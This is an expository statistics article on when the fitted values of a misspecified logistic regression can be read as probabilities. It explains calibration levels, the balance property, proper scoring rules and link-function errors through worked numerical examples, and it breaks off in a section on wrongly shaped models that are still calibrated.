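# When the fitted values of a misspecified logistic regression can be read as probabilities, and when to check their calibration

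## Logistic regression, fitted values and what calibration means

Logistic regression is a statistical method for outcomes that either happen or do not, such as whether a patient has diabetes or a borrower defaults. The user supplies past cases with known outcomes and a few measurements on each case, called predictors. The method produces a formula that turns the predictors of any case into a number between 0 and 1, called the fitted value or predicted risk. Doctors, lenders and researchers usually read this number as the probability of the event. But the formula almost always leaves out variables that matter, and it has a shape chosen for convenience. Whether the number can still be read as a probability depends on what exactly one means by that.

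### From predictors to a fitted value

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, and a probability of 0.2 to odds of 0.25. The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds, or logit. It is 1.39 for a probability of 0.8, 0 for 0.5 and −1.39 for 0.2, and it can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity. That makes it convenient for regression. A weighted sum of predictors can also take any value, so a model that set the probability itself equal to such a sum could predict −0.2 or 1.3. Logistic regression sets the log-odds equal to the sum instead:

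log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

The right-hand side is the linear predictor, written η. Solving for p gives the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)). Its graph is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0.5 where η is 0 and flattens towards 0 and 1 without reaching either.

The lecture notes *Logistic Regression* contain an example with data on 200 women of the Pima, a Native American people with very high rates of type 2 diabetes. The outcome is diabetes, and the predictors are whether the woman has ever been pregnant (1 or 0) and her diastolic blood pressure in mm Hg. The intercept is −3.165, the coefficient for pregnancy is −0.468 and the coefficient for blood pressure is 0.040. For a woman who has been pregnant and has a blood pressure of 80, the linear predictor is −3.165 − 0.468 + 0.040 × 80 = −0.433. Since e^0.433 is about 1.542, her fitted value is 1/(1 + 1.542), or 0.39.

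Coefficients act on the log-odds, so their effect on the fitted value varies from case to case. A previous pregnancy multiplies the odds by e^(−0.468), about 0.63, whatever the blood pressure. This lowers the fitted value from 0.51 to 0.39 at a blood pressure of 80, and from 0.32 to 0.23 at 60.

The coefficients come from maximum likelihood. Any trial set of coefficients gives each woman in the data a fitted value. A woman with diabetes contributes her fitted value, and a woman without it contributes one minus hers. The product of these contributions is the likelihood, which is the probability, according to the formula, of exactly the outcomes that occurred. (Multiplying them assumes that the outcomes are independent given the predictors.) Software searches step by step for the coefficients that maximize this product. At the maximum, the fitted values in the fitting data add up to the observed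 number of events, a useful result called the balance property. The search does not test whether a formula of this form is true for any choice of coefficients.

### When a number between 0 and 1 is a probability

The logistic function maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, so falling in that range is no evidence that a fitted value is a probability. For example, applying the function to the house number 3 gives 0.95, which is not the probability of anything. A fitted value of 0.39 can be read as a probability of diabetes if, among many women with that fitted value, about 39 in 100 have the disease. Data on outcomes can show when this is false.

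In a classic definition from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a weather forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. We can check this using only the forecasts and the weather, without knowing the "true" probability of rain on any particular day. Dawid doubted that such a probability has practical meaning, and the same doubt arises over whether an individual patient has one true risk.

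A frequency also depends on the group in which it is measured, which here could be people with the same predictors or people with the same fitted value. In the diabetes model, a woman who has never been pregnant and has a blood pressure of about 68 gets the same fitted value, 0.39, as a previously pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 80. Suppose that 49 in 100 women in the first group have diabetes, against 29 in 100 in the second, and that the groups are the same size. Then 0.39 matches the frequency in the two groups combined but not in either one. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* makes the same distinction between the risk among people with given predictors and the risk among people with a given prediction. Much of the disagreement over whether a model's outputs "are probabilities" is about which of these two risks is meant.

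### Misspecified models

For a given set of predictors, a logistic regression is a family of formulas, one for each choice of coefficients. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, say that a model is misspecified when the truth lies outside the family. For logistic regression, this means that no choice of coefficients reproduces the true event probabilities given the predictors. As the sample grows, the estimates settle on the best approximation in the family, but the gap between that approximation and the truth remains, as *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out for the logistic case. A perfectly specified model is an ideal, and *Models as Approximations II* (2016) holds that in reality there are only degrees of misspecification.

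A logistic regression can be misspecified by having the wrong shape. Take three groups of equal size, whose members have zero, one or two risk factors for some disease. The true risks are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, so one risk factor alone does no harm but two together do. In a logistic regression on the number of risk factors, each additional factor must raise the log-odds by the same amount, but the true log-odds are −2.20, −2.20 and 0.85. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood gives a linear predictor of −3.14 + 1.86 × (number of risk factors), and the fitted values are about 0.041, 0.217 and 0.641. The fitted value is more than twice the true risk in the middle group and less than half the true risk in the lowest group. Overlooked interactions, where the effect of one predictor depends on another, are also errors of shape, as is a wrong link function (the transformation, here the logit, that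 connects the probability to the weighted sum).

The other way to misspecify the model is to leave out a variable. *Synthesis of clinical prediction models under different sets of covariates* describes a true model in which the log-odds depend on X and Z, and a fitted model that uses X alone. The diabetes example leaves out age and blood glucose, and when the lecture notes add them, the fit improves far more than chance could explain (p is about 5 × 10⁻¹²). Some women with a fitted value of 0.39 must therefore belong to groups with much higher or lower rates of diabetes, which the two-predictor model cannot distinguish.

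These errors have different effects. In the three-group example, the fitted value differs from the event rate even among people with the same values of every predictor in the model. Omitting a variable does not always cause this. A model with a single yes-or-no predictor can match the event rate in both groups exactly, however many causes of the disease it omits, and by the definition above it is then not misspecified. Its fitted values average over differences that the predictor does not capture. With more predictors, or continuous ones, omitting a variable often distorts the shape as well.

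### Four levels of calibration

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and event frequencies. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate, so a model can satisfy it even if every person's predicted risk is wrong, as long as the errors cancel.

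Weak calibration adds a condition on the spread of the predicted risks. To check it, an analyst fits a second, very small logistic regression, with the log-odds of the predicted risk as its only predictor:

logit P(Y=1) = a + b · logit(predicted risk)

Here Y=1 means the event happens. The coefficient b is the calibration slope. The calibration intercept is the value of a in a second fit with b fixed at 1, according to the documentation of the R package CalibrationCurves. Weak calibration means a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 indicates that predicted risks are too extreme, meaning too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk, while a slope above 1 indicates that they are too close to the average.

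Moderate calibration is Dawid's condition that, for every r, a share r of the cases with predicted risk r have the event. Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to equal the event frequency for every combination of predictor values.

The three groups from the previous example are enough to distinguish all the levels. Their true risks are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, so the overall event rate is 0.30.

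| Predicted risks for the three groups | Highest level reached | What goes wrong at the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.35 | none | the average is 0.15, half the event rate |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 | mean | the calibration slope is 0.70 |
| 0.041, 0.217, 0.641 | weak | of the cases with predicted risk 0.217, only 10% have the event |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 | moderate | the cases with predicted risk 0.40 mix a group at 0.10 with a group at 0.70 |
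| 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | strong | nothing |

The misspecified logistic regression predicts risks of 0.041, 0.217 and 0.641. Their calibration slope is exactly 1 and their intercept exactly 0, because the small regression used to check calibration belongs to the same family as the original model and cannot improve on it. The slope and intercept can therefore be perfect even when the predicted risk is wrong by a factor of two for a third of the population.

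Van Calster and colleagues recommend aiming for moderate calibration. Strong calibration would require a fully correct model, and they argue that pursuing it encourages needlessly complex models. They also prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do no harm, meaning they are on average no worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, show that for yes-or-no outcomes several definitions that statisticians developed separately all reduce to moderate calibration. It is also the strongest condition that can be stated using only forecasts and outcomes, since strong calibration also involves the predictors. People who say "calibrated" without an adjective normally mean moderately calibrated.

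No real model satisfies these equalities exactly, so in practice they need tolerances. A simulation study, *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), counts a model as mean-calibrated if the average predicted risk is within 0.01 of the truth, and as weakly calibrated if the intercept is also within 0.1 of 0 and the slope within 0.1 of 1. Moderate calibration also requires the average distance between predicted risk and event frequency to be at most 0.015. When the event rate is 3 percent, the study multiplies its tolerances on the probability scale by 0.3, because an error of 0.01 is large next to a risk of 0.03. The tolerances are a convention, and the study repeats its results with all of them halved and doubled.

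### Discrimination

A model can rank cases well and still give them inaccurate predicted risks. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases with the event above cases without it. The usual measure is the c statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The c statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

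If the correct risks of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70 are all halved, the order of the groups does not change, so the c statistic (AUC) stays at 0.82, but every group now has twice as many events as predicted. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Dividing all the predicted risks from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

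Predictions can likewise be well calibrated but rank people poorly. The predicted risks 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40 are moderately calibrated, but their c statistic is only 0.66. A forecast of 0.30 for everyone is also calibrated, but it does not rank them at all. Dawid makes the same point about a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day.

Two British models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease show why the difference matters in practice. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report a comparison in two million patients, where QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham one of 0.776. The two models therefore ranked patients about equally well, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. As a result, if treatment started at a predicted risk of 20 percent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men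 aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206.

### The Brier score and log loss

Two common measures compare the predicted risks directly with the outcomes. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Log loss is the average, over all cases, of −log(p) if the event happened and −log(1 − p) if it did not. It equals the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of cases, so the maximum likelihood coefficients are those with the lowest log loss in the fitting data. Lower is better for both measures. They differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after a prediction of 0.01, the squared error is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. If the prediction was 0.001, the squared error barely changes, but the log loss rises to 6.9.

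Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the two rules to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. If the event happens with frequency π, the expected Brier score of a prediction p is (p − π)² + π(1 − π), which is smallest when p equals π. The average absolute error |p − y| is a plausible alternative, but it is not proper. For a group with a true risk of 0.10, the expected error is 0.18 if the forecaster reports 0.10 and 0.10 if the forecaster reports 0, so the false report gets the better score.

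A good score does not guarantee calibration, because, as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes of the Brier score, it reflects both calibration and discrimination. In the three-group example, the expected Brier score is 0.13 for the correct risks, 0.17 for the halved risks and 0.19 for the moderately calibrated risks of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40. Lower scores are better, and log loss gives the same order (0.42, 0.52 and 0.56). Choosing between the last two sets by either score would therefore favor the halved risks, although they are wrong for every group and fail even mean calibration.

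## What fitting by maximum likelihood guarantees when the model is wrong

Maximum likelihood picks one set of coefficients even when a logistic regression is misspecified, and the resulting fitted values still satisfy some exact equations. These equations make certain totals correct. They also guarantee perfect results on two common calibration checks when the checks use the fitting data, even if the predicted risks are badly wrong.

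### The score equations and the balance property

Software usually maximizes the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks at the same coefficients as the likelihood itself. Write y for a case's outcome (1 or 0), p for its fitted value and η for its linear predictor. The case contributes log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not. Since log(p/(1 − p)) equals η, both possibilities fit into one expression:

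y·η − log(1 + e^η)

If η increases slightly, this expression changes at the rate y − e^η/(1 + e^η), which is simply y − p. Increasing the coefficient of a predictor x by a small amount increases η by x times that amount, so the whole log-likelihood changes at the rate Σ x(y − p), summed over all cases. At the peak this rate must be zero for every coefficient. The intercept acts like the coefficient of a predictor that is 1 for everyone, which gives

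Σ (y − p) = 0

Σ x(y − p) = 0, for every predictor x

These are the score equations, and together they make up the balance property. The intercept's equation makes the fitted values add up to the number of events. In the diabetes model with pregnancy and blood pressure as predictors, pregnancy is 1 for women who have been pregnant and 0 for the others, so its equation makes the fitted values of the women who have been pregnant add up to the number of them who have diabetes. Subtracting this from the overall total gives the same agreement for the women who have never been pregnant. Under the blood pressure equation, the sum of each woman's blood pressure times her fitted value equals the total blood pressure of the women with diabetes. statsandstuff's *Calibration in logistic regression and other generalized linear models*, a blog post with a similar derivation, describes the fitted values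 as "partially calibrated".

The derivation does not require the model to be true. *The Balance Property* (Wüthrich, 2026) states explicitly that the balance property comes from the estimation procedure and does not depend on how the data were generated. Wüthrich credits the result to Nelder and Wedderburn. In insurance, Wüthrich's field, the property means that the prices from a fitted model add up to the losses in the data.

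How much the balance property guarantees depends on the predictors. If the model has a separate yes-or-no predictor for each occupation, for example, the predicted and observed numbers of events match in every occupation, as *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points out. If the predictors are pure noise, a case considered in a comment on a notebook that ogrisel posted on GitHub, balance guarantees little beyond a match in the overall total.

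### The three-group example worked out

The three-group example shows how much error the score equations allow. Let x be −1, 0 and 1 for people with zero, one and two risk factors. Subtracting one from the count changes the intercept but not the fitted values. Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the observed event rates equal the true risks of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70.

The intercept's equation requires the three fitted values to add up to 0.90. The equation for x requires the fitted value at x = 1 to exceed the one at x = −1 by 0.60. Two equations cannot determine three numbers, and every solution has the form

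0.10 − t, 0.10 + 2t, 0.70 − t

for some t. The true risks are the solution with t = 0, so they satisfy the score equations too. But the model also requires the three log-odds to be evenly spaced, and at t = 0 they are −2.20, −2.20 and 0.85. Only t ≈ 0.0587 gives even spacing. The log-odds are then −3.14, −1.28 and 0.58, the linear predictor is −1.28 + 1.86x, and the fitted values are about 0.041, 0.217 and 0.641.

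| x | Events | Sum of fitted values | Events minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 41.3 | 58.7 |
| 0 | 100 | 217.3 | −117.3 |
| 1 | 700 | 641.3 | 58.7 |

The model predicts 900 events in total, and 900 occur. Weighted by x, the predicted total is 641.3 − 41.3 = 600, which matches the observed 700 − 100. But only 10 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 22 percent have the event. The model predicts too many events in this middle group and too few in the other two, so the errors cancel in the total. They also cancel when weighted by x, because the other two groups have equal shortfalls and lie at equal distances on either side of the middle group. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about insurance prices, where global balance does not ensure local balance.

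A post on R-bloggers has an even smaller example that can be checked by hand, a logistic regression with two yes-or-no predictors fitted to nine rows of data. Both kinds of score equation hold to within rounding error, but the rows with predictions of 0.454, 0.546 and 0.636 have event rates of 0.500, 0.500 and 0.667. The post explains that the model cannot produce the correct frequencies because their log-odds are not a weighted sum of the two predictors.

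### Where the fit goes as the data grow

The coefficients that a misspecified fit approaches as the data grow are those that minimize the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a group with true risk q and predicted risk p, this divergence is

D(q, p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. It is also the expected extra log loss from predicting p when the true risk is q. In the middle group of the example, D is 0.10·log(0.10/0.217) + 0.90·log(0.90/0.783), or about 0.048. It is 0.032 in the lowest group and 0.008 in the highest, for an average of 0.029. The fitted model's expected log loss is therefore 0.449, against 0.420 for the true risks, and no other intercept and slope give a lower expected loss.

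The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) explain why maximum likelihood has this limit. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood for any given coefficients approaches its expected value, which is a constant that depends only on the truth, minus the divergence between truth and model. So in the limit, maximizing the likelihood minimizes the divergence. The standard reference is White (1982), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, which established that the estimates converge to a well-defined limit. White also warned that this limit may not be the quantity the analyst wants, and that the usual significance tests are invalid under misspecification.

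*Active sets of predictors for misspecified logistic regression* (Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, 2016) studies the logistic case and calls the limit the Kullback-Leibler projection of the truth on the model. This projection satisfies the score equations with the true risks in place of the outcomes, so balance holds in the population as well as in the sample. The individual coefficients can be much less informative. The paper constructs examples in which a predictor that affects the true risk has a zero coefficient in the projection, and others in which an irrelevant predictor has a nonzero coefficient.

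The projection is the best approximation only on average, so it depends on how many people are in each group. If the middle group in the example had 2,000 members instead of 1,000, the fitted values would be about 0.026, 0.174 and 0.626, although nobody's true risk had changed. The fit improves in the middle group, which now counts for more, and gets worse in the others. A correctly specified model would approach the same coefficients with either set of group sizes.

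*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) compares logistic regression on two kinds of artificial data. When the data come from a logistic model, the calibration error approaches zero as the number of cases per predictor grows. When they come from a probit model, whose S-shaped curve is the cumulative normal distribution, the error levels off at a nonzero value for every predicted risk examined except about 0.937.

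### Why the slope and intercept are perfect in the fitting data

For a model fitted by logistic regression, the log-odds of the predicted risk are just the linear predictor η. The second regression, which gives the calibration slope, is therefore

logit P(Y=1) = a + b·η

If the analyst fits the second regression to the same data as the original model, its score equations are Σ(y − r) = 0 and Σ η(y − r) = 0, where r is its fitted value. When a = 0 and b = 1, r equals the original fitted value p, so the equations become Σ(y − p) = 0 and Σ η(y − p) = 0.

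The original model's intercept equation is exactly Σ(y − p) = 0, so that one holds. For the other, recall that η is β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, which means that

Σ η(y − p) = β₀ Σ(y − p) + β₁ Σ x₁(y − p) + β₂ Σ x₂(y − p) + …

The original score equations make every sum on the right zero, so a = 0 and b = 1 solve the second regression. This is the only solution because that regression's log-likelihood has a single peak, provided that η is not the same for everyone. The calibration slope is therefore exactly 1. The calibration intercept is estimated with b fixed at 1, so only Σ(y − p) = 0 has to hold, and the intercept is exactly 0.

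This proof does not use the true risks. Any logistic regression with an intercept, fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood, has a calibration slope of 1 and a calibration intercept of 0 in the data used to fit it, so these values are no evidence for the model. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) describes such a model as weakly calibrated "by definition" on its development data. In *calibration slope*, a thread on the Stata forum Statalist, someone fits several models with one predictor each, checks them on the same data and is puzzled to get a slope of 1 every time.

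On new data, the slope and intercept can reveal real errors, but only those that a straight line on the log-odds scale can describe. New people from the same three groups, in the same proportions and with the same true risks, would again give a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about 0.

### Saturated models

A saturated logistic regression has a free parameter for every combination of predictor values, so it is the only kind that cannot have the wrong shape. In the three-group example, adding x² as a predictor saturates the model, because it then has three coefficients for three groups.

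When a model has as many coefficients as groups, the analyst can rewrite it with a separate yes-or-no predictor for each group without changing the fitted values. The score equation for each predictor then makes the fitted values in its group add up to the group's number of events. Since everyone in a group has the same fitted value, that value is the group's observed event rate. In the three-group example, the fitted values become 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. In the nine-row example, adding the product of the two predictors gives four coefficients for four combinations, and the fitted values become the observed frequencies, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3.

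Fitted values that match the observed frequencies are only as useful as those frequencies, which are crude when few people share a combination of predictor values. A combination with three people can only get a fitted value of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. (The logistic function never reaches 0 or 1, so the coefficients diverge in those cases.) Twenty yes-or-no predictors already have more than a million combinations, most of which would be empty in any ordinary dataset, and a continuous predictor such as blood pressure puts no natural limit on the number. Most models therefore have far fewer coefficients than combinations, and the score equations fix only a few weighted totals of the fitted values.

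### Penalties, weights and other links

The balance property requires plain maximum likelihood with the logit link. Several common changes to the procedure break it.

Penalties are probably the most frequent. To limit overconfidence in small samples, software often subtracts a penalty for large coefficients from the log-likelihood. With the ridge penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared coefficients, the score equation for a predictor with coefficient β becomes

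Σ x(y − p) = λβ

With the penalty, the weighted totals no longer match. If the penalty excludes the intercept, the overall total still matches, but the calibration slope in the fitting data now exceeds 1, because the penalty has pulled the predicted risks towards the average. If the penalty includes the intercept, the overall total doesn't match either. For a rare event the intercept β₀ is usually negative, so Σ(y − p) = λβ₀ is negative, and the model predicts more events than occurred. This may explain a complaint by Rachel Melamed that Reynolds (2016) quotes in *biased predictions in logistic regression*, on the mailing list of the Python library scikit-learn. Melamed's data had a success rate below 5 percent, and the predicted number of successes was always above the observed number. Melamed, who suspected the intercept was the cause, did not see the discrepancy after relaxing the penalty.

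If each case has a weight w, maximum likelihood guarantees that the weighted totals match, Σ w·p = Σ w·y, which is how Wüthrich defines balance, but not that the unweighted totals match. Giving every member of the middle group a weight of 2 has the same effect on the fit as doubling the group's size, so the fitted values are again 0.026, 0.174 and 0.626. The weighted totals are both 1,000, but the 3,000 people have 900 events and their fitted values add up to only 826. Weights that depend on the outcome, as in class weighting, distort the predicted risks even if the model is correct.

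Other link functions add a factor to the score equations that weights each error y − p. In a probit regression fitted by maximum likelihood, this weight varies with the fitted value, so the weighted sum of the errors is zero but the plain sum generally is not. For the three groups, probit regression gives fitted values of about 0.044, 0.244 and 0.624, which predicts 913 events instead of 900. Insurers who use such links often shift the intercept after fitting until the totals agree. Wüthrich shows that imposing the correct total as a constraint during fitting is more accurate in large samples, at least when the model is otherwise right. Both methods correct the overall total, but neither removes errors in the shape of the fitted curve.

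### How scikit-learn's documentation changed

People easily mistake these guarantees for calibration, as one widely read manual shows. In version 0.20, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* stated that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default as it directly optimizes log-loss". The claim remained in version 1.1. By version 1.4.2, the manual still said "by default" but gave the logit link and the balance property as the reason instead.

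Neither reason is sufficient. The three-group model minimizes log loss and has the balance property, yet its fitted values are wrong by a factor of two in two of the three groups. The words "by default" were also a poor choice because the library's default fit includes a penalty. OpenML, a repository of machine learning experiments, lists the default setting as C = 1.0, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength.

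By version 1.6, the manual described logistic regression only as "more likely to return well calibrated predictions by itself". The current text adds that the balance property holds when the fit is unpenalized. It also explains that logistic regression does well in the manual's comparison plot because the artificial data follow a model of the right form and the penalty is well tuned.

### When minimizing the loss does give calibration

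The old wording is not true in general, though it has a sound basis. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so among all possible predictions only the true risks achieve the best expected score, and true risks are calibrated. But logistic regression can choose only among predictions of its own form, which may not include the true risks. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, quote scikit-learn's claim, reject it as a general statement and work out what condition would make it true.

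Their counterexample has a single predictor x. Cases without the event are spread evenly between −3 and 1, cases with the event are spread evenly between −1 and 3, and there are equally many of each. The true risk is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The best-fitting logistic curve has an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 1.45. At x = 0.9 it gives a predicted risk of 0.79, although only half of the cases there have the event. Setting the slope to 0 would give a constant prediction of 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, but maximum likelihood selects the sloping curve because it has a lower log loss. Similarly, in the example with three groups, a constant prediction of 0.30 is calibrated but has a log loss of 0.611, against 0.449 for the miscalibrated fit.

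The condition that Błasiok and colleagues propose concerns adjustments, which are rules that replace each predicted risk with another number, for example every 0.22 with 0.10, without using the predictors again. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment lowers its expected loss. An adjustment must give all cases with the same predicted risk the same new number, and the expected loss for those cases is lowest when that number is their event frequency. An adjustment can therefore lower the loss exactly when some predicted risk differs from the event frequency among the cases that share it.

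Real predictors are at best approximately calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version with numbers in it. They allow only gradual adjustments, in which two predicted risks that differ by 0.01 may receive corrections that differ by at most 0.01. For the Brier score, let G be the largest reduction that such an adjustment can achieve. Their measure of miscalibration, the smooth calibration error S, is the largest possible average of (y − p)·w(p), where the weight w(p) lies between −1 and 1 and may change no faster than p itself. The theorem is

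S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

A predictor is therefore nearly calibrated, in this sense, exactly when gradual adjustments can reduce its loss very little. A similar result holds for log loss, with the adjustments made to the log-odds.

In the three-group example, the best adjustment changes the predicted risks 0.041 and 0.217 to 0.10, and 0.641 to 0.70. It is gradual enough to count, and it lowers the Brier score by about 0.007 and log loss by 0.029. The smooth calibration error S is only about 0.012, although the predicted risks are off by 0.078 on average. Positive and negative errors at neighboring predicted risks largely cancel in S because the weight cannot change quickly enough to separate them, so a small S does not rule out substantial errors at particular predicted risks.

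The theorem also explains why logistic regression is vulnerable to miscalibration. After fitting, no adjustment of the form a + b·η can reduce the loss on the fitting data, because the adjusted model belongs to the same family, which is also why the in-sample slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. A curved adjustment usually produces a model outside the family, so it can still reduce the loss. A decision tree, by contrast, can freely change the prediction for each of its final groups. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large neural networks are often well calibrated for a related reason, since a few extra layers can carry out many adjustments of the output. However, the theorem concerns expected loss in the population, so testing whether an adjustment helps requires outcomes that were not used in the fit.

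## Errors from a functional form chosen for convenience

A model can contain all the right predictors and still be wrong about how they combine into a risk. The score equations fix only a few weighted totals of the fitted values, and the model's functional form determines the rest. Most analysts use their software's default form, which assumes that each predictor has a linear effect on the log-odds and that no predictor's effect depends on another. It also assumes that the curve from linear predictor to risk is symmetric and approaches 0 and 1 at its ends.

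### Where each assumption goes wrong

When the fitted log-odds are a straight line in blood pressure, a ten-unit increase multiplies the fitted odds by the same factor at 60 as at 110. If the true log-odds rise slowly at first and then steeply, the best straight line crosses the true curve twice. The fitted values are then too low at both ends of the range of predicted risk and too high in the middle, as in the three-group example. If the true log-odds level off, the fitted values are too high at both ends and too low in the middle.

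Omitted interactions are harder to find. *A modified Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links* (Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory, 2026) reports a simulation in which a predictor x has a true coefficient of 0.6 in half of the cases and 1.1 in the other half. A model without the interaction fits a single slope between the two. Where x is high, it predicts too much risk for the first half and too little for the second, and where x is low it does the reverse. Groups of cases with similar predicted risk contain members of both halves, so the errors largely cancel within each group. With 1,000 cases, a test that compares predicted and observed events within such groups detected the interaction in only 8 percent of the simulated datasets, when 5 percent would be expected by chance. A test that groups cases by their predictor values detected it in 90 percent.

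The logistic curve is symmetric, so it approaches 1 in the same way as it approaches 0. The standard asymmetric alternative is the complementary log-log link, p = 1 − exp(−e^η). Its curve approaches 1 faster than it approaches 0, as *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions* (2026) explains. In a classic dataset of this kind, from 1935, Bliss exposed 481 flour beetles to eight doses of carbon disulphide. At the two highest doses, 121 of 122 beetles died, but a logistic regression on log dose predicts only about 118 deaths. The complementary log-log curve bends upward on the log-odds scale, so the logistic fit is again too low at both ends and too high in between.

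Researchers disagree about how much the link matters. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) criticizes the almost automatic choice of the logit, but argues that the common links predict about equally well. This is nearly true of the logit and the probit. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that once the probit coefficients are multiplied by 1.7, the two curves differ by at most about 0.01. But differences this small matter when risks are small. Where the probit curve gives a risk of 0.00135, the rescaled logistic curve gives 0.006, more than four times as much. So when the true curve is a probit, a logistic regression's fitted values are too high near 0 and too low near 1. The textbook also finds that the complementary log-log curve differs from the logistic much more than the probit does.

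The last assumption is that the event becomes practically certain, or practically impossible, if the predictors are extreme enough. Researchers on perception usually reject this, because people sometimes press the wrong button however clear the stimulus is. They fit a curve with a floor and a ceiling, which *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) writes as

p = γ + (1 − γ − κ)·F

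Here F is an ordinary S-shaped curve, γ is the floor and 1 − κ is the ceiling. The logistic curves that the AI evaluation group METR fits to task success have no such ceiling. If the true risk never exceeds 0.90, an ordinary logistic regression overestimates risk at the top of the curve. Maximum likelihood reduces this error by flattening the whole curve, which creates errors elsewhere.

### How distant cases tilt the curve

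Suppose three groups of equal size, at x = −1, 0 and 1, have true risks of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. Their log-odds lie on a straight line, so a logistic regression fits them perfectly. Now add a fourth group of the same size at x = 5, where the risk has reached a ceiling of 0.90.

| x | True risk | Model fitted to the first three groups | Model fitted to all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
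| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.96 |

The distant group cuts the slope from 1.39 to 0.64. Although its data are correct, adding it makes predictions much worse for cases with x between −1 and 1. This happens because the score equation, Σ x(y − p) = 0, weights each error by x, so an error at x = 5 has five times the weight of an equal error at x = 1.

By the same equation, distant cases distort the fit mainly when their outcomes differ from the curve's predictions. If the curve predicts a risk near 1 and the event happens, y − p is almost zero and the case has hardly any influence. If the event does not happen, y − p is close to −1 and is multiplied by x. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) finds this asymmetry in the influence of a single case on the maximum likelihood estimate. In an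 example in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011), adding five and then ten outliers to the cases without the event shrinks the slope towards zero.

One wrong response can distort the slope of a curve that is forced to reach 1. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who tries to detect a visual stimulus in six blocks of 50 trials. They fit a Weibull curve, which is S-shaped like the logistic, and force it to reach 1. After 299 trials the slope is 1.045. On the last trial, with the strongest stimulus, the observer blinks and guesses wrong, and the slope falls to 0.560. If the curve's ceiling is allowed to lie up to 0.06 below 1, the slope after the same mistake is 1.062. In their simulations, forcing the curve to reach 1 underestimated the slope by up to 30 percent, and collecting more trials did not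 reduce this bias.

Predictions outside the range of the data have even less protection against a wrong functional form. The model fitted to the first three groups is calibrated in the strictest sense, since its predicted risk is exact for every value of x in the data, but at x = 5 it predicts odds of 1,024 to 1 when the true odds are 9 to 1. The balance property holds only for the cases used in the fit, and a calibration check can test predictions only in the region where outcomes have been observed. Beyond that region, the accuracy of a prediction depends entirely on whether the assumed shape still holds.

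### A wrong shape that is perfectly calibrated

The wrong shape produces miscalibrated risks in the earlier three-group example, but a wrong shape can also leave calibration intact. Suppose three groups of equal size, at x = −1, 0 and 1, have true risks of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.50, because too little and too much of something are both harmful. The score equation for x requires the two outer groups to have equal fitted values. A logistic curve that rises or falls would give them different values, so the slope must be zero, and everyone gets the overall event rate of 0.367.

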